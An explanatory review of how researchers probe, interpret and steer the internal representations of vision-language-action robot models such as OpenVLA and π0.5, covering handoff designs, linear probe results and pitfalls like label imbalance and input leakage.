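# Reading and steering the internal representations of vision-language-action robot models

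## What these robot models are and where information passes to the motor controller

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, often along with the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. This further training teaches the network to imitate the operators by assigning high probability to the movement the operator made at each recorded moment.

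The vision-language model inside a VLA is called the backbone. In many recent designs, the backbone passes vectors (long lists of numbers) to a smaller network, the action expert, which turns them into motor commands. These vectors carry much of the information the action expert has about the scene and the request, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at the numbers.

Researchers have applied methods from the study of language models to the handoff and the layers behind it. They try to find out what information the vectors contain, describe it in words, test whether the action expert depends on it, and edit it to change the robot's motion. An operator who could do all this might notice, before the arm moved, that a robot was about to grasp the wrong object, and might correct the mistake without retraining the model.

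### From an instruction to a movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Its design is simple enough to follow from end to end. Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a bowl and a plate, and a person types "put the bowl on the plate".

The model receives the camera image at 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders divide it into 256 small patches and compute a vector for each patch. SigLIP contributes mostly information about what things are, and DINOv2 contributes mostly spatial detail. A small network, the projector, converts the patch vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. The instruction is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has its own learned vector. The language model, Llama 2, receives the image and instruction vectors as one sequence.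 *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses "token" for any slot in such a sequence, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a robot action. This wider sense is more useful for robot models.

Inside the language model the sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them:

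$$z_{\ell+1} = z_\ell + f_\ell(z_\ell)$$

Here $z_\ell$ is a table with one row per token, and $f_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$. The rows are the activations, or hidden states, that researchers read and edit. $f_\ell$ includes attention, which lets one position take in information from others. The row for "bowl" starts as a stored vector that is the same in every scene, but attention can add information about where the bowl is in the current scene.

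In most language models, a position can use information only from earlier positions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes how this affects three newer VLAs. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image precedes the instruction, so the vectors at image positions are the same whatever the instruction. π0.5 allows attention in both directions between image and instruction, so its image vectors can depend on the request. A search for "the requested object" at the image positions can therefore succeed in π0.5, but it will fail in the other two unless the scene alone reveals which object was requested.

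After its last layer, OpenVLA outputs an action as text tokens. Each action is seven numbers that describe a small change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The model outputs one token per number. To make this possible, the designers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each number in the training data into 256 equal bins, and assigned each bin one of the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. For example, if the range for forward motion were −1 to +1 centimetre (an invented figure), a step of half a centimetre would fall in bin 192, and the model would output that bin's token. The arm executes the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. A full attempt at the task, in which every action changes what the camera sees next, is called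 a rollout.

Six actions a second is slow for delicate work, and many later models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found in *FAST* that OpenVLA's bins work badly for chunks. A chunk of fifty actions with seven numbers each needs 350 tokens, and at high control rates each number hardly differs from its value one step earlier, so a network can score well in training by copying the previous value. Their solution, which resembles JPEG compression, represents each number's changes over the chunk as a sum of cosine waves, rounds the coefficients so that most become zero, and packs the rest into a much shorter string of tokens. The resulting model, π0-FAST, still outputs actions from the backbone's own vocabulary, as OpenVLA does. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces a halfway design, OpenVLA-OFT,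 which keeps OpenVLA's backbone but replaces the final choice of a vocabulary entry with a four-layer network that outputs continuous numbers.

### Models with a separate action expert

Black and colleagues built π0 by joining PaliGemma, a backbone of 3 billion parameters, to a new network of 300 million parameters that handles only the robot's joint state and actions. This network, called the action expert, outputs 50 future actions at a time, and the model can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second.

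The action expert generates the chunk by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in several small steps toward a plausible chunk, computing at each step the direction in which to move. In training, the procedure mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and penalises the squared difference between the network's output and $A - \epsilon$, the straight path from noise to action. For a single number with $A = 4$ and $\epsilon = -1$, the right direction is 5 at every point on the path, and ten steps of size 0.1 lead from −1 to 4. The π0 paper prints the direction with its sign reversed, as $\epsilon - A$, although its sampling rule adds the network's output; Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, print it the way the sampling rule requires.

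The random start lets the model produce one of several valid movements instead of their average. An operator may reach for a bowl from the left or from the right, and a network that averaged the two recorded movements would do neither. The randomness also complicates experiments because the same scene and request can yield different movements, so *Causal Analysis* holds the noise fixed when comparing an ordinary run with an altered one. The backbone runs only once per chunk. π0 stores the backbone's results and reuses them in all ten steps of the action expert, so a change to the stored vectors reaches every step.

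π0.5 adds a stage in words. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the backbone first writes a subtask, which for the bowl and the plate might be "pick up the bowl", and the action expert then works from the subtask in place of the original request. With $o$ for the observation, $\ell$ for the request, $\hat\ell$ for the subtask and $a$ for the action chunk, the model factors as

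$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

A person can read the subtask, but it leaves most of the movement open. "Pick up the bowl" does not specify where on the rim the fingers close or how fast the hand comes down. The action expert depends on vectors for these details.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a 2.2-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots that combines a 1.34-billion-parameter vision-language model with a flow-matching network. The model generates sixteen actions in four steps, which takes about 64 milliseconds. *SmolVLA* (2025) presents a smaller model that keeps the backbone's weights fixed during robot training and trains only the action expert. MolmoBot has a 36-layer backbone that passes information to its action expert at every layer.

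### Forms of handoff, from widest to narrowest

The design that passes the most information gives the action expert something from every token at every layer. π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 all use this design. In MolmoBot the action expert receives each layer's activations, while in MolmoAct2 and π0.5 it receives keys and values, which are vectors that each layer computes from its activations for attention. In π0.5 information flows only from the backbone to the action expert, because no position in the backbone can attend to the action expert. Each of π0.5's 18 layers holds 2,048 numbers per token, so an input of 1,000 tokens produces about 37 million numbers, from which the layers compute the shorter keys and values. The action expert may need little of this, since patching experiments in *Causal Analysis* traced most of the backbone's influence to between one and three adjacent layers.

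SmolVLA uses only the first half of the backbone's layers, which its designers found to be a good compromise between performance and the amount of computation. GR00T N1 uses only one layer, giving its action expert the vectors from the backbone's 12th layer for all tokens, with 64 tokens for each camera frame and the rest for the text. NVIDIA's team found that vectors from this middle layer gave faster inference and higher success rates than vectors from the last layer. A plausible reason is that the last layers of a language model specialise in choosing the next word, which isn't needed for motor control.

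LangForce reduces the number of tokens passed to the action expert. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned query tokens, which represent no word or image patch, after the image and the instruction. These tokens collect information through attention from everything before them, and only their 64 vectors go to the action expert. Queries placed between the image and the instruction therefore receive no information from the instruction. Lian and colleagues use this placement in training to estimate what the robot would do from the image alone.

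In the narrowest designs, the backbone passes a single vector to the motor controller. LCB (Latent Codes as Bridges), a 2024 research design by Shentu and colleagues, adds a token named ACT to a language model and passes the vector at that token to a low-level motor policy. Figure's *Helix* announcement describes the same idea in a commercial humanoid. Its backbone, System 2, has seven billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second, condensing the task into "a single continuous latent vector". System 1, a motor network of 80 million parameters, takes the latest available vector and issues commands for the upper body 200 times a second, so each vector serves for about 22 to 29 commands. System 1 also receives the camera images and joint state directly. The vector therefore need not contain the position of an object such as a bowl, and if the position can't be found there, System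 1 may still get it from the cameras. Figure's later announcement, *Introducing Helix 02*, still describes System 1 as depending on "latents" from System 2 but does not specify how many.

Interpretability research has concentrated on handoffs wider than a single vector. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) covers the most models, with more than 420,000 rollouts on six: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 (a successor of GR00T N1) and ACT (a policy unrelated to LCB's token of the same name). *Causal Analysis* covers the three models whose action experts draw on every layer. Together, the two studies cover handoffs from all layers, half the layers and a single layer, as well as a backbone that outputs actions without a separate expert. Neither study includes Helix, and neither of Figure's announcements reports an attempt to interpret the vector Helix passes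 to its motor controller. As far as these sources show, nobody has examined a single-vector handoff in a deployed robot.

### Why the vectors are unreadable

Figure trains Helix's two systems together with the single objective of reducing the error in the robot's actions. Corrections pass back from System 1 into System 2 through the vector that connects them. Training therefore adjusts the vector's values to reduce that error, and nothing in the objective rewards values that a person could interpret.

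Nor can a person hope to learn the code one number at a time. Suppose that the motor network begins by multiplying the incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W h = (W R^{-1})(R h),$$

so a backbone that sent the scrambled vector $Rh$ to a motor network with the matching matrix $WR^{-1}$ would move the robot in exactly the same way. Training has no reason to prefer one version to the other. The seventeenth number may mean something by itself, but nothing guarantees it, and most methods therefore look for directions in the space of activations, that is, for weighted combinations of many numbers.

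Backbones differ in what they learn during robot training. SmolVLA keeps its backbone unchanged from earlier training on images and text, and GR00T N1 keeps the language part of its backbone fixed. π0.5 continues to learn captions, object locations and subtasks alongside movements, which may keep its vectors closer to language than Helix's. But these objectives also score only the final output, such as a word or a box around an object, and do not directly constrain the intermediate vectors.

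Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, object that dual systems communicate through "black-box" vectors. Their backbone instead sends coarse movement directions, with far fewer bins per number than OpenVLA's 256, and a second network with its own vision encoder fills in the detail. On LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm performs household manipulation tasks in four subsets (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), Libra-VLA averaged 97.2 percent success against 96.9 percent for π0.5, so the more readable signal did not lower success there. A person can tell from a coarse direction where the hand is heading, but not which object or which reading of the instruction sent it that way. The counterpart to LIBERO for physical robots is DROID, a large collection of recordings of a real robot arm doing many tasks in everyday surroundings. π0-FAST learned from DROID to follow typed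 requests in places absent from its training data.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

A VLA can score well on a benchmark without using instructions. Lian and colleagues trained one on LIBERO using only images, and it still succeeded in 90.2 percent of Spatial tasks, 99.6 percent of Object tasks and 86.0 percent of Long tasks, compared with 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 percent for a model with instructions. Each scene in these subsets belongs to one task, so the model can infer the task from the image. In the Goal subset, where several tasks share the same bowls, stove and drawer, success was 97.4 percent with instructions and 9.8 percent without. A researcher could probably recover the name of the task from the image-only model's activations in the first three subsets, but would be wrong to conclude that the model was following instructions.

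Four claims about the vectors are easy to confuse: the information in them can be decoded, it can be expressed in words, the action expert uses it, and editing it gives control. Each can be true without the next, as a hypothetical example shows. A robot is asked to "put the bowl on the plate", and a researcher records the vectors passed to its action expert over a thousand rollouts, along with the bowl's true position.

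Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the model makes any use of it. The usual instrument is a linear probe,

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

whose weights $w$ and $b$ the researcher fits on some of the rollouts and tests on the others. Say that the probe locates the bowl to within a centimetre. The researcher then trains a second network to turn the same vectors into sentences, and it produces "the robot is near a bowl" every time, wherever the bowl stands. The position is decodable, and the attempt to put it into words has failed.

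Information is expressible in words if some procedure turns the vectors into sentences that state it correctly and change when it changes. An improved translator writes "the bowl is left of the plate" or "the bowl is right of the plate", and is correct each time. With the bowl on the left, the researcher replaces the activations at the word "bowl" with those from another run, in which the bowl was on the right. The translator's sentence switches to "right", which accurately describes the information in the new activations, but the arm still goes left because the action expert gets the location from other tokens.

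The action expert uses information if a change to that information inside the model, with the images, the request and the noise held fixed, changes the actions accordingly. Replacing activations from one run with those from another, as the researcher has just done, is activation patching. Say that the same swap at a different group of tokens does send the arm to the right. Encouraged, the researcher tries to make the hand land three centimetres further left than it otherwise would, and adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations at those tokens throughout the rollout:

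$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A small $\alpha$ has no effect, and a larger one makes the hand tremble and drop the bowl. The action expert used the location, but the edit gave no control over it, perhaps because $h'$, unlike a patched vector, does not come from a real run and resembles nothing in training.

Activation steering means changing a model's activations, while its weights stay fixed, to control the robot's motion. The edits give control if they change the motion as intended, by a predictable amount and over whole rollouts, while the robot still completes its task.

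The four claims are ordered for convenience, and the later ones do not always presuppose the earlier ones. An action expert can depend on information that no linear probe recovers, or that no sentence describes well, such as the exact curve of an approach. Successful steering also does not establish how the model ordinarily operates. If adding $\alpha w$ moves the hand to the left, the action expert responds to that direction under intervention, but the model may not rely on it otherwise.

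## Reading objects, relations and robot state with linear probes

Decodability is the easiest of the four claims to test. A linear probe needs only recorded activations and a label for each one, and the robot model's weights stay as they are. For a continuous quantity, such as the height of a bowl, the researcher chooses the $w$ and $b$ of the probe $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$ to make the squared error as small as possible. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, the probe outputs a probability:

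$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy over $N$ labelled frames,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true in frame $i$ and 0 if it is false. This loss punishes confident mistakes. If the bowl is on the plate, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

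Researchers keep the probe linear to limit what it can compute. A large network with access to the camera image could learn to locate the bowl by itself, so its success would not be evidence that the VLA encodes the bowl's location.

Researchers start with rollouts or recorded demonstrations. For each frame, they save the activations of every layer and attach a label, which in simulation usually comes from the simulator's record of where everything is. A layer holds hundreds of tokens, so many studies average their vectors before training the probe. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) averages separately over the words that name the object, the patches of each camera image and the action tokens. Averaging keeps the probe small but dilutes local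 information. A bowl that covers 5 of 256 image patches contributes about 2 percent of the average, so a probe can miss information that an action expert could still use, because the action expert receives the tokens separately.

The researcher next splits the data into training and test sets by whole episodes, because frames a fifth of a second apart look almost the same. If two such frames were divided between the sets, the probe could score well by recognising near-copies. Finally, the researcher fits a separate probe for each layer and scores it on the test episodes. Reporting only the layer with the best test score slightly overstates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Xu avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

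### Object relations in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial subset. In each of the subset's ten tasks, the robot must move a black bowl onto a plate. The instructions differ only in the phrase that locates the bowl, such as "next to the ramekin". They ran the model until they had five successful episodes of each task, 50 in total.

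Detector functions in the simulator labelled each statement in a list as true or false for every frame. The 224 object-state statements, such as on(bowl_1, plate_1), record whether one object is behind, in front of, left of, right of, inside or on another, whether an object is on the table, whether a container is open and whether the stove is on. The 12 action-state statements record whether the robot has grasped an object and whether it should be moving towards one. At the start of a typical episode, should-move-towards(bowl_1) is true. When the gripper closes, grasped(bowl_1) becomes true and the plate becomes the target. At the end, on(bowl_1, plate_1) becomes true.

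OpenVLA's language model has 32 transformer layers. Counting the vectors that enter the first one, there are 33 hidden layers to probe, each with 4,096 numbers. Lu and colleagues trained two probes on each, one for the object state and one for the action state, for a total of 66. Each probe gives an independent probability for every statement in its list. Before training the probes, they removed statements that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the training frames. This eliminated every statement about objects being on the table and about the stove, because most objects never left the table and the stove stayed off.

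Accuracy exceeded 0.90 at most layers for both object states and action states. Only the probes on layer 0, the vectors that enter the first transformer layer, were markedly less accurate. Contrary to Lu and colleagues' prediction, object states were not easiest to decode in early layers, nor action states in later ones. They had expected this pattern because early layers might represent basic visual and spatial properties, and in later layers the model has combined the image with the instruction.

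Lu and colleagues also connected the probes to DIARC, a cognitive architecture (a program that reasons with explicit statements about the world). A user picks a command in DIARC's interface, DIARC sends it to OpenVLA, and OpenVLA moves a simulated arm. At every step, one probe on the best layer for object states and another on the best layer for action states output zeros and ones, which DIARC stores as beliefs. A person can watch the beliefs change beside the camera picture and scroll back through them after the task. DIARC could use the beliefs to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and inside the drawer, but these could come from errors in the probes as well as errors in OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues leave intervention by DIARC to future work and don't measure how many mistakes the system catches.

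### High accuracy on rare labels

Suppose that a relation, say that the bowl is inside the drawer, is true in 10 percent of frames. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time, which is the level that Lu and colleagues report for most layers. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by scoring the true frames and the false frames separately and averaging the two:

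$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true frames called true}}{\text{all true frames}} + \frac{\text{false frames called false}}{\text{all false frames}}\right).$$

A probe that always outputs "no" classifies none of the true frames and all of the false ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. A useful probe might correctly classify 60 percent of the true frames and 95 percent of the false ones. Its plain accuracy is 91.5 percent, barely above that of the constant probe, but its balanced accuracy is 77.5 percent.

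The example applies directly to Lu and colleagues' results. Their filter keeps a statement that is true in only 2 percent of frames, for which always answering "no" is 98 percent accurate. They did not balance the classes because the filter had already removed the most extreme cases, and they report plain accuracy, averaged over all statements of the same type. A type with many statements that are rarely true could therefore reach 0.90 without using the activations. They don't report how often each statement was true, so readers can't work out from the paper how much of the score comes from this imbalance.

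Lopsided labels probably don't explain all of the probes' accuracy. A probe can learn to answer "no" every time using only its constant $b$, so the probes on layer 0 should have done about as well as a constant answer or better. Probes on later layers clearly did better than those on layer 0 in every category, which suggests that the later activations contribute real information. The action statements are also less lopsided than many of the object relations. A robot that picks up a bowl and carries it to a plate spends a good part of the episode moving towards each of them, so a constant answer would often be wrong. An accuracy above 0.90 is more impressive for these statements, though the probe may have relied on a shortcut.

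Xu reports balanced accuracy and subtracts the score of random guessing.

### Fixed layouts and successful episodes

Lu and colleagues doubt their own high scores for another reason. In the ten tasks, every object except the two black bowls starts in the same place. The robot always picks up one of those bowls and puts it on the plate, and the instruction states where the bowl is. A probe could therefore score well without any information about where things are in the current image. Nearly every label is determined by which of the ten tasks is under way, which the instruction reveals, and whether the robot is approaching the bowl, carrying it or finished. That makes only thirty combinations. Splitting the data by episode doesn't help, because episodes of the same task can fall on both sides of the split. LangForce's image-only model did well on the same subset for a similar reason, since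 each scene belonged to one task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe predicts it accurately on new data like its training data. They call it strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when someone changes the inputs in a way that changes the right answer. Their example is a probe for the height of whichever object the instruction names. If that object was a red mug in all the training data, the probe may have learned to predict the red mug's height, and would then keep doing so when the instruction names a blue bowl.

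Lu and colleagues' results are evidence of weak decodability. To test for strong decodability, a researcher could put the bowl somewhere that none of the ten tasks puts it, leave the instruction and the other objects unchanged, and check whether the probe's answers follow the bowl. The robot's own movements may not follow an object that has been moved. In a simulated task in which a fine-tuned π0.5 had to put a named fruit on a plate, Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the fruit with another object before the robot started. The robot grasped the fruit in its new place in only 3 of 18 episodes. In the others it went to the old location, although the count may miss some failed attempts at the right fruit. The fruit's new position may still have been decodable from the model's activations, but one can't assume so.

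Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used more varied layouts. They probed OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. Because there was only one task, the probe could not infer the layout from the task. They collected 788 states from 50 layouts and tested on held-out episodes. They took activations from the last layer, at the 56 positions from which OpenVLA-OFT computes its next eight actions of seven numbers each. Before probing, they compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most.

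Positions are continuous, so they report $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the average position $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0. The probes for the current positions of the two mugs scored as follows.

| Object | Horizontal, x | Horizontal, y | Height |
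|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.956 |
| Yellow-and-white mug | 0.580 | 0.814 | 0.965 |

An $R^2$ of 0.58 still leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.58}$, or about 65 percent of the spread of the positions. For a height with an $R^2$ of 0.965, the error is about 19 percent. Heights are probably easier because a mug leaves the table only when the gripper lifts it, so the height of the hand and the state of the gripper nearly determine the mug's height. Horizontal positions depend more on where the mug stood in that layout, especially for the yellow-and-white mug, which the robot moves second. Its scores of 0.58 and 0.81 may therefore be the better guide to how well OpenVLA-OFT's last layer encodes the position of an object that the robot hasn't touched yet. Both are well above zero, which is the most that guessing a constant position could score.

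Restricting the data to successful episodes creates a different problem. If every grasp succeeds, "the robot has grasped the bowl" and "the gripper has closed near the bowl" are true in the same frames, so no test on such data can show which one a probe has learned. When the gripper closes near the bowl but misses it, only the second statement is true. A probe that had learned that statement would wrongly indicate a successful grasp, just when an operator would most want a warning from a system like DIARC.

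The remedy is to record failed rollouts as well and test the probe on them. Lu and colleagues excluded failures by design, and Xu uses recorded demonstrations. Their labels also come from the true state of the world or from facts about the object, not from what the model represents. When the model represents the scene correctly and the task goes well, researchers can't use the data to distinguish a probe that tracks the world from one that tracks the model's representation of it. To test whether a probe could reveal perceptual errors, they would need episodes that contain them.

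### The robot's own position and movement

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) probed for the robot's own state. They call their probes observers, a control theory term for a device that estimates a system's hidden state from signals it can measure. Three of the state's seven numbers give the hand's position, three give its orientation and one gives how far the gripper is open. An action is a change in these seven numbers. They needed to know which of these quantities a linear map could recover because they later edit activations to steer the robot.

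They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of real robots. Probes at every layer predicted each position and orientation as a continuous number and the gripper as open or closed. The paper prints a cross-entropy loss, which suits only the gripper, but describes regression for the continuous quantities. They compared the probes with constant guesses, using the training-data average for the continuous quantities and the more common state for the gripper. The gripper comparison addresses the problem of rare labels, since a probe's accuracy is informative only if it exceeds that of the constant guess. They show results only from the best layer for each quantity.

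Buurmeijer and colleagues conclude that the transformer layers of these models encode robot states and actions linearly. However, in the abstract of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they write that probes recover action-related quantities accurately from π0.5, but that in OpenVLA these quantities are "poorly linearly separable".

The contrast may have more to do with OpenVLA's output format than with how much it represents. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 tokens for each number in an action, and its training doesn't require the direction for bin 120 to lie between those for bins 119 and 121. So the last layer could determine the right token perfectly and still give a poor linear fit to the size of the movement. π0.5 computes continuous actions with its action expert. The two models also ran on different data, one on simulated data and the other on recordings of physical robots,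 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

Buurmeijer and colleagues base their observers on a definition that counts a feature as observable at a layer if some function of the activation returns it exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that this function can be arbitrarily complicated, so an observable feature may still be hard to read, and that real probes don't recover features exactly. They instead require a linear map and accept a small error. Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiments also use a linear map and measure its error, so the objection applies more to their formal definition than to their results.

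Probe results for the position of the hand are harder to interpret than those for the position of a bowl, because many VLAs receive the robot's state as an input. In π0 the state goes to the action expert, while π0.5 and π0-FAST can receive it as text in the prompt. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes how designs differ in their representation of the state and in whether they inject it into the backbone or into the module that generates actions. If the prompt contains the height of the hand, a probe that finds this height in the backbone may show only that a few layers preserved the input. If the state goes only to the action module, the same finding is more interesting, because the backbone must have computed the height from the camera images.

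The same leak can affect labels about objects. The gripper's opening strongly suggests whether the robot has grasped something, and the hand's position gives the position of any object it holds. Comparing a probe with a constant guess doesn't expose the leak, because a probe that reads a copied input easily does better. A researcher can instead withhold the state and fit the probe again, or fit a second probe directly to the model's inputs and measure how much better the probe on the activations does. Xu withheld the state, giving π0, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 a state vector of zeros and leaving the state text out of the prompts for π0.5 and π0-FAST. Lu and colleagues didn't need to, because OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, so the gripper information their probes recovered must have come from the image or from regularities in the tasks.

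### Mass, material and fragility

Xu probed seven VLAs to find out whether they encode object properties that a camera does not show directly, such as weight. The models were π0, π0.5, π0-FAST, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7, OpenVLA and VLA-JEPA, which also learns to predict latent representations. The probes covered twelve properties of 200 objects from OXE, a large pool of robot recordings, and 88 from DROID. Five of the properties are physical (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size). The others include material, colour, price, the kind of room where people usually keep the object, and whether it makes a sound.

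The labels came from the language model GPT-4.1. For properties that can be ranked, such as mass, GPT-4.1 compared every pair of objects by name, and a statistical model turned its answers into a ranking. GPT-4.1's judgments matched human or measured references in 97 percent of comparisons for size, about 84 percent for mass and 79 percent for deformability. Xu had no reference for friction, price, location, colour or disposability.

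The probe for an ordered property takes the difference between two objects' activations and predicts which of them ranks higher:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = w \cdot (x_i - x_j) + b,$$

where a positive score means that object $i$ comes out as, for example, heavier than object $j$. Xu took one frame from 30 percent of the way through each episode and tested the probes only on pairs of objects absent from training. This is a more demanding test than new episodes with familiar objects, because a probe can't score by remembering that the mug is heavier than the napkin. It is also a small one. The 780 test pairs from OXE come from only 40 objects, so a few unusual objects can influence many of the pairs.

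On average across the models, probes decoded all twelve properties above chance from each kind of token. The words that name the object were the best source for ten of the twelve. Probes on these words beat chance by 0.19 for mass and for fragility, 0.30 for price, 0.31 for sound, 0.37 for material and 0.41 for category, such as food or tool. Xu concludes that physical properties are among the hardest to decode.

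Mass is hard to compare directly with category and material because the questions have different numbers of possible answers. The mass question has two, so chance is 0.5 and the probe can beat it by at most 0.5. If there were eight categories (a number invented for illustration), chance would be 0.125 and the probe could beat it by up to 0.875. The gain over chance would then be 38 percent of the maximum for mass and 47 percent for category, a much smaller difference than between the raw gains of 0.19 and 0.41. Price and sound also have two possible answers and still score clearly higher than mass, so Xu's conclusion holds where the scales are the same.

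The labels depend on the object's name, and the probes worked best on the words that name the object. A language model can learn from text that an anvil is heavier than a feather, without any robot training. To see what robot training adds, Xu ran the same probes on the vision-language models from which the seven VLAs were built. This is close to probing the raw inputs, since it measures how much information was available before robot training. At the words that name the object, robot training reduced decodability for eleven of the twelve properties, including a drop of 0.10 for fragility and 0.08 for mass. At the image tokens of the third-person camera, decodability rose by 0.08 for mass and 0.03 for fragility. The probes' success with mass therefore comes mostly from the earlier training on text and images, with perhaps a small contribution from the robot data at the image tokens.

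A probe with so many weights and so few examples may also memorise its training labels. π0.5 has 2,048 numbers per token and only 160 OXE objects remain for training, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels to those objects, even random ones. Xu penalises large weights and tests on new objects, which keeps memorised answers out of the score. Another control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, and see how much of the performance remains.

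Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this control for task progress, using small neural networks of increasing size as probes on the first layer of π0.5's language model. Even the larger probes did far better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so flexibility alone didn't explain their success. Lu and colleagues report no shuffled run, but one would help little with their main problem, because shuffling also destroys the link between the task and the layout. A probe that had learned to recognise the ten tasks would pass the control by doing well on the true labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

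Xu also used representational similarity analysis to measure whether a property shapes the activations as a whole, which a probe can't show. The method checks whether objects that are alike in some respect also have similar activations, and gives a correlation between −1 and 1. At the object's name, the strongest correlations were 0.29 for location and 0.28 for material. Fragility had no positive correlation at the image or action tokens, although the probes could decode it from both. This is possible because a probe needs only one direction, which may account for very little of the activation. Decoding a property also doesn't show that the model uses it to choose actions. When Xu made objects heavier in simulation and signalled the change in the instruction or the image, most of the models lifted them much as before.

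## Reading state changes, task progress and coming failure

A probe for the position of a bowl, or for the robot's grip on it, reads something that is already true when the camera takes its image. To stop a mistake in time, an operator needs to know what will happen next. That depends on what the robot does, which the image doesn't show. The next state may also be so close to the current one that predicting it accurately proves nothing. If the bowl moves half a centimetre, a probe that outputs its current position will be nearly right about its next one.

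Researchers have probed VLAs for three kinds of information about the future. A state change is the difference between the scene now and the scene a fixed number of steps later, whatever actions the robot takes. An action outcome is a quantity, such as the height of a mug, measured after the robot carries out a particular action sequence, even one it would not choose. Progress and failure risk describe the whole attempt, in terms of how much of the task remains or how likely the robot is to fail. A probe can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it might predict that the hand is about to move left but not whether this will knock over a cup.

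### State changes in OpenVLA

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for state changes without choosing any objects or relations to label. They averaged the vectors that OpenVLA's vision system computes for the image patches, which gives one embedding $e_t$ for each frame. The label is the transition vector, the difference between two embeddings $K$ steps apart:

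$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t.$$

Subtracting the present embedding means the probe gets no credit for the parts of the scene that don't change. Molinari and colleagues used recordings of 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each subset, and trained linear probes and two-layer neural networks on activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The best probe for each subset and interval was always linear and had the following $R^2$ on test data.

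| Steps ahead, $K$ | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With an $R^2$ of 0.09, the probe's typical error is about 95 percent of the spread, so it predicts very little about the next step in the Long subset. The embedding changes only slightly over one step, and most of that change is noise. Over thirty steps, the arm moves far enough for the signal to outweigh the noise. Intervals longer than thirty steps did not improve the scores significantly, and the scores fell after about 100 steps.

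To check how much OpenVLA's layers add to their input, Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the embedding $e_t$ alone. Probes on the activations did better in every subset and at every interval. The comparison slightly favours the activation probes, because the best one was picked from four layers and, in 12 of the table's 16 cases, also received the embedding. Still, most of the confidence intervals for the two kinds of probe don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

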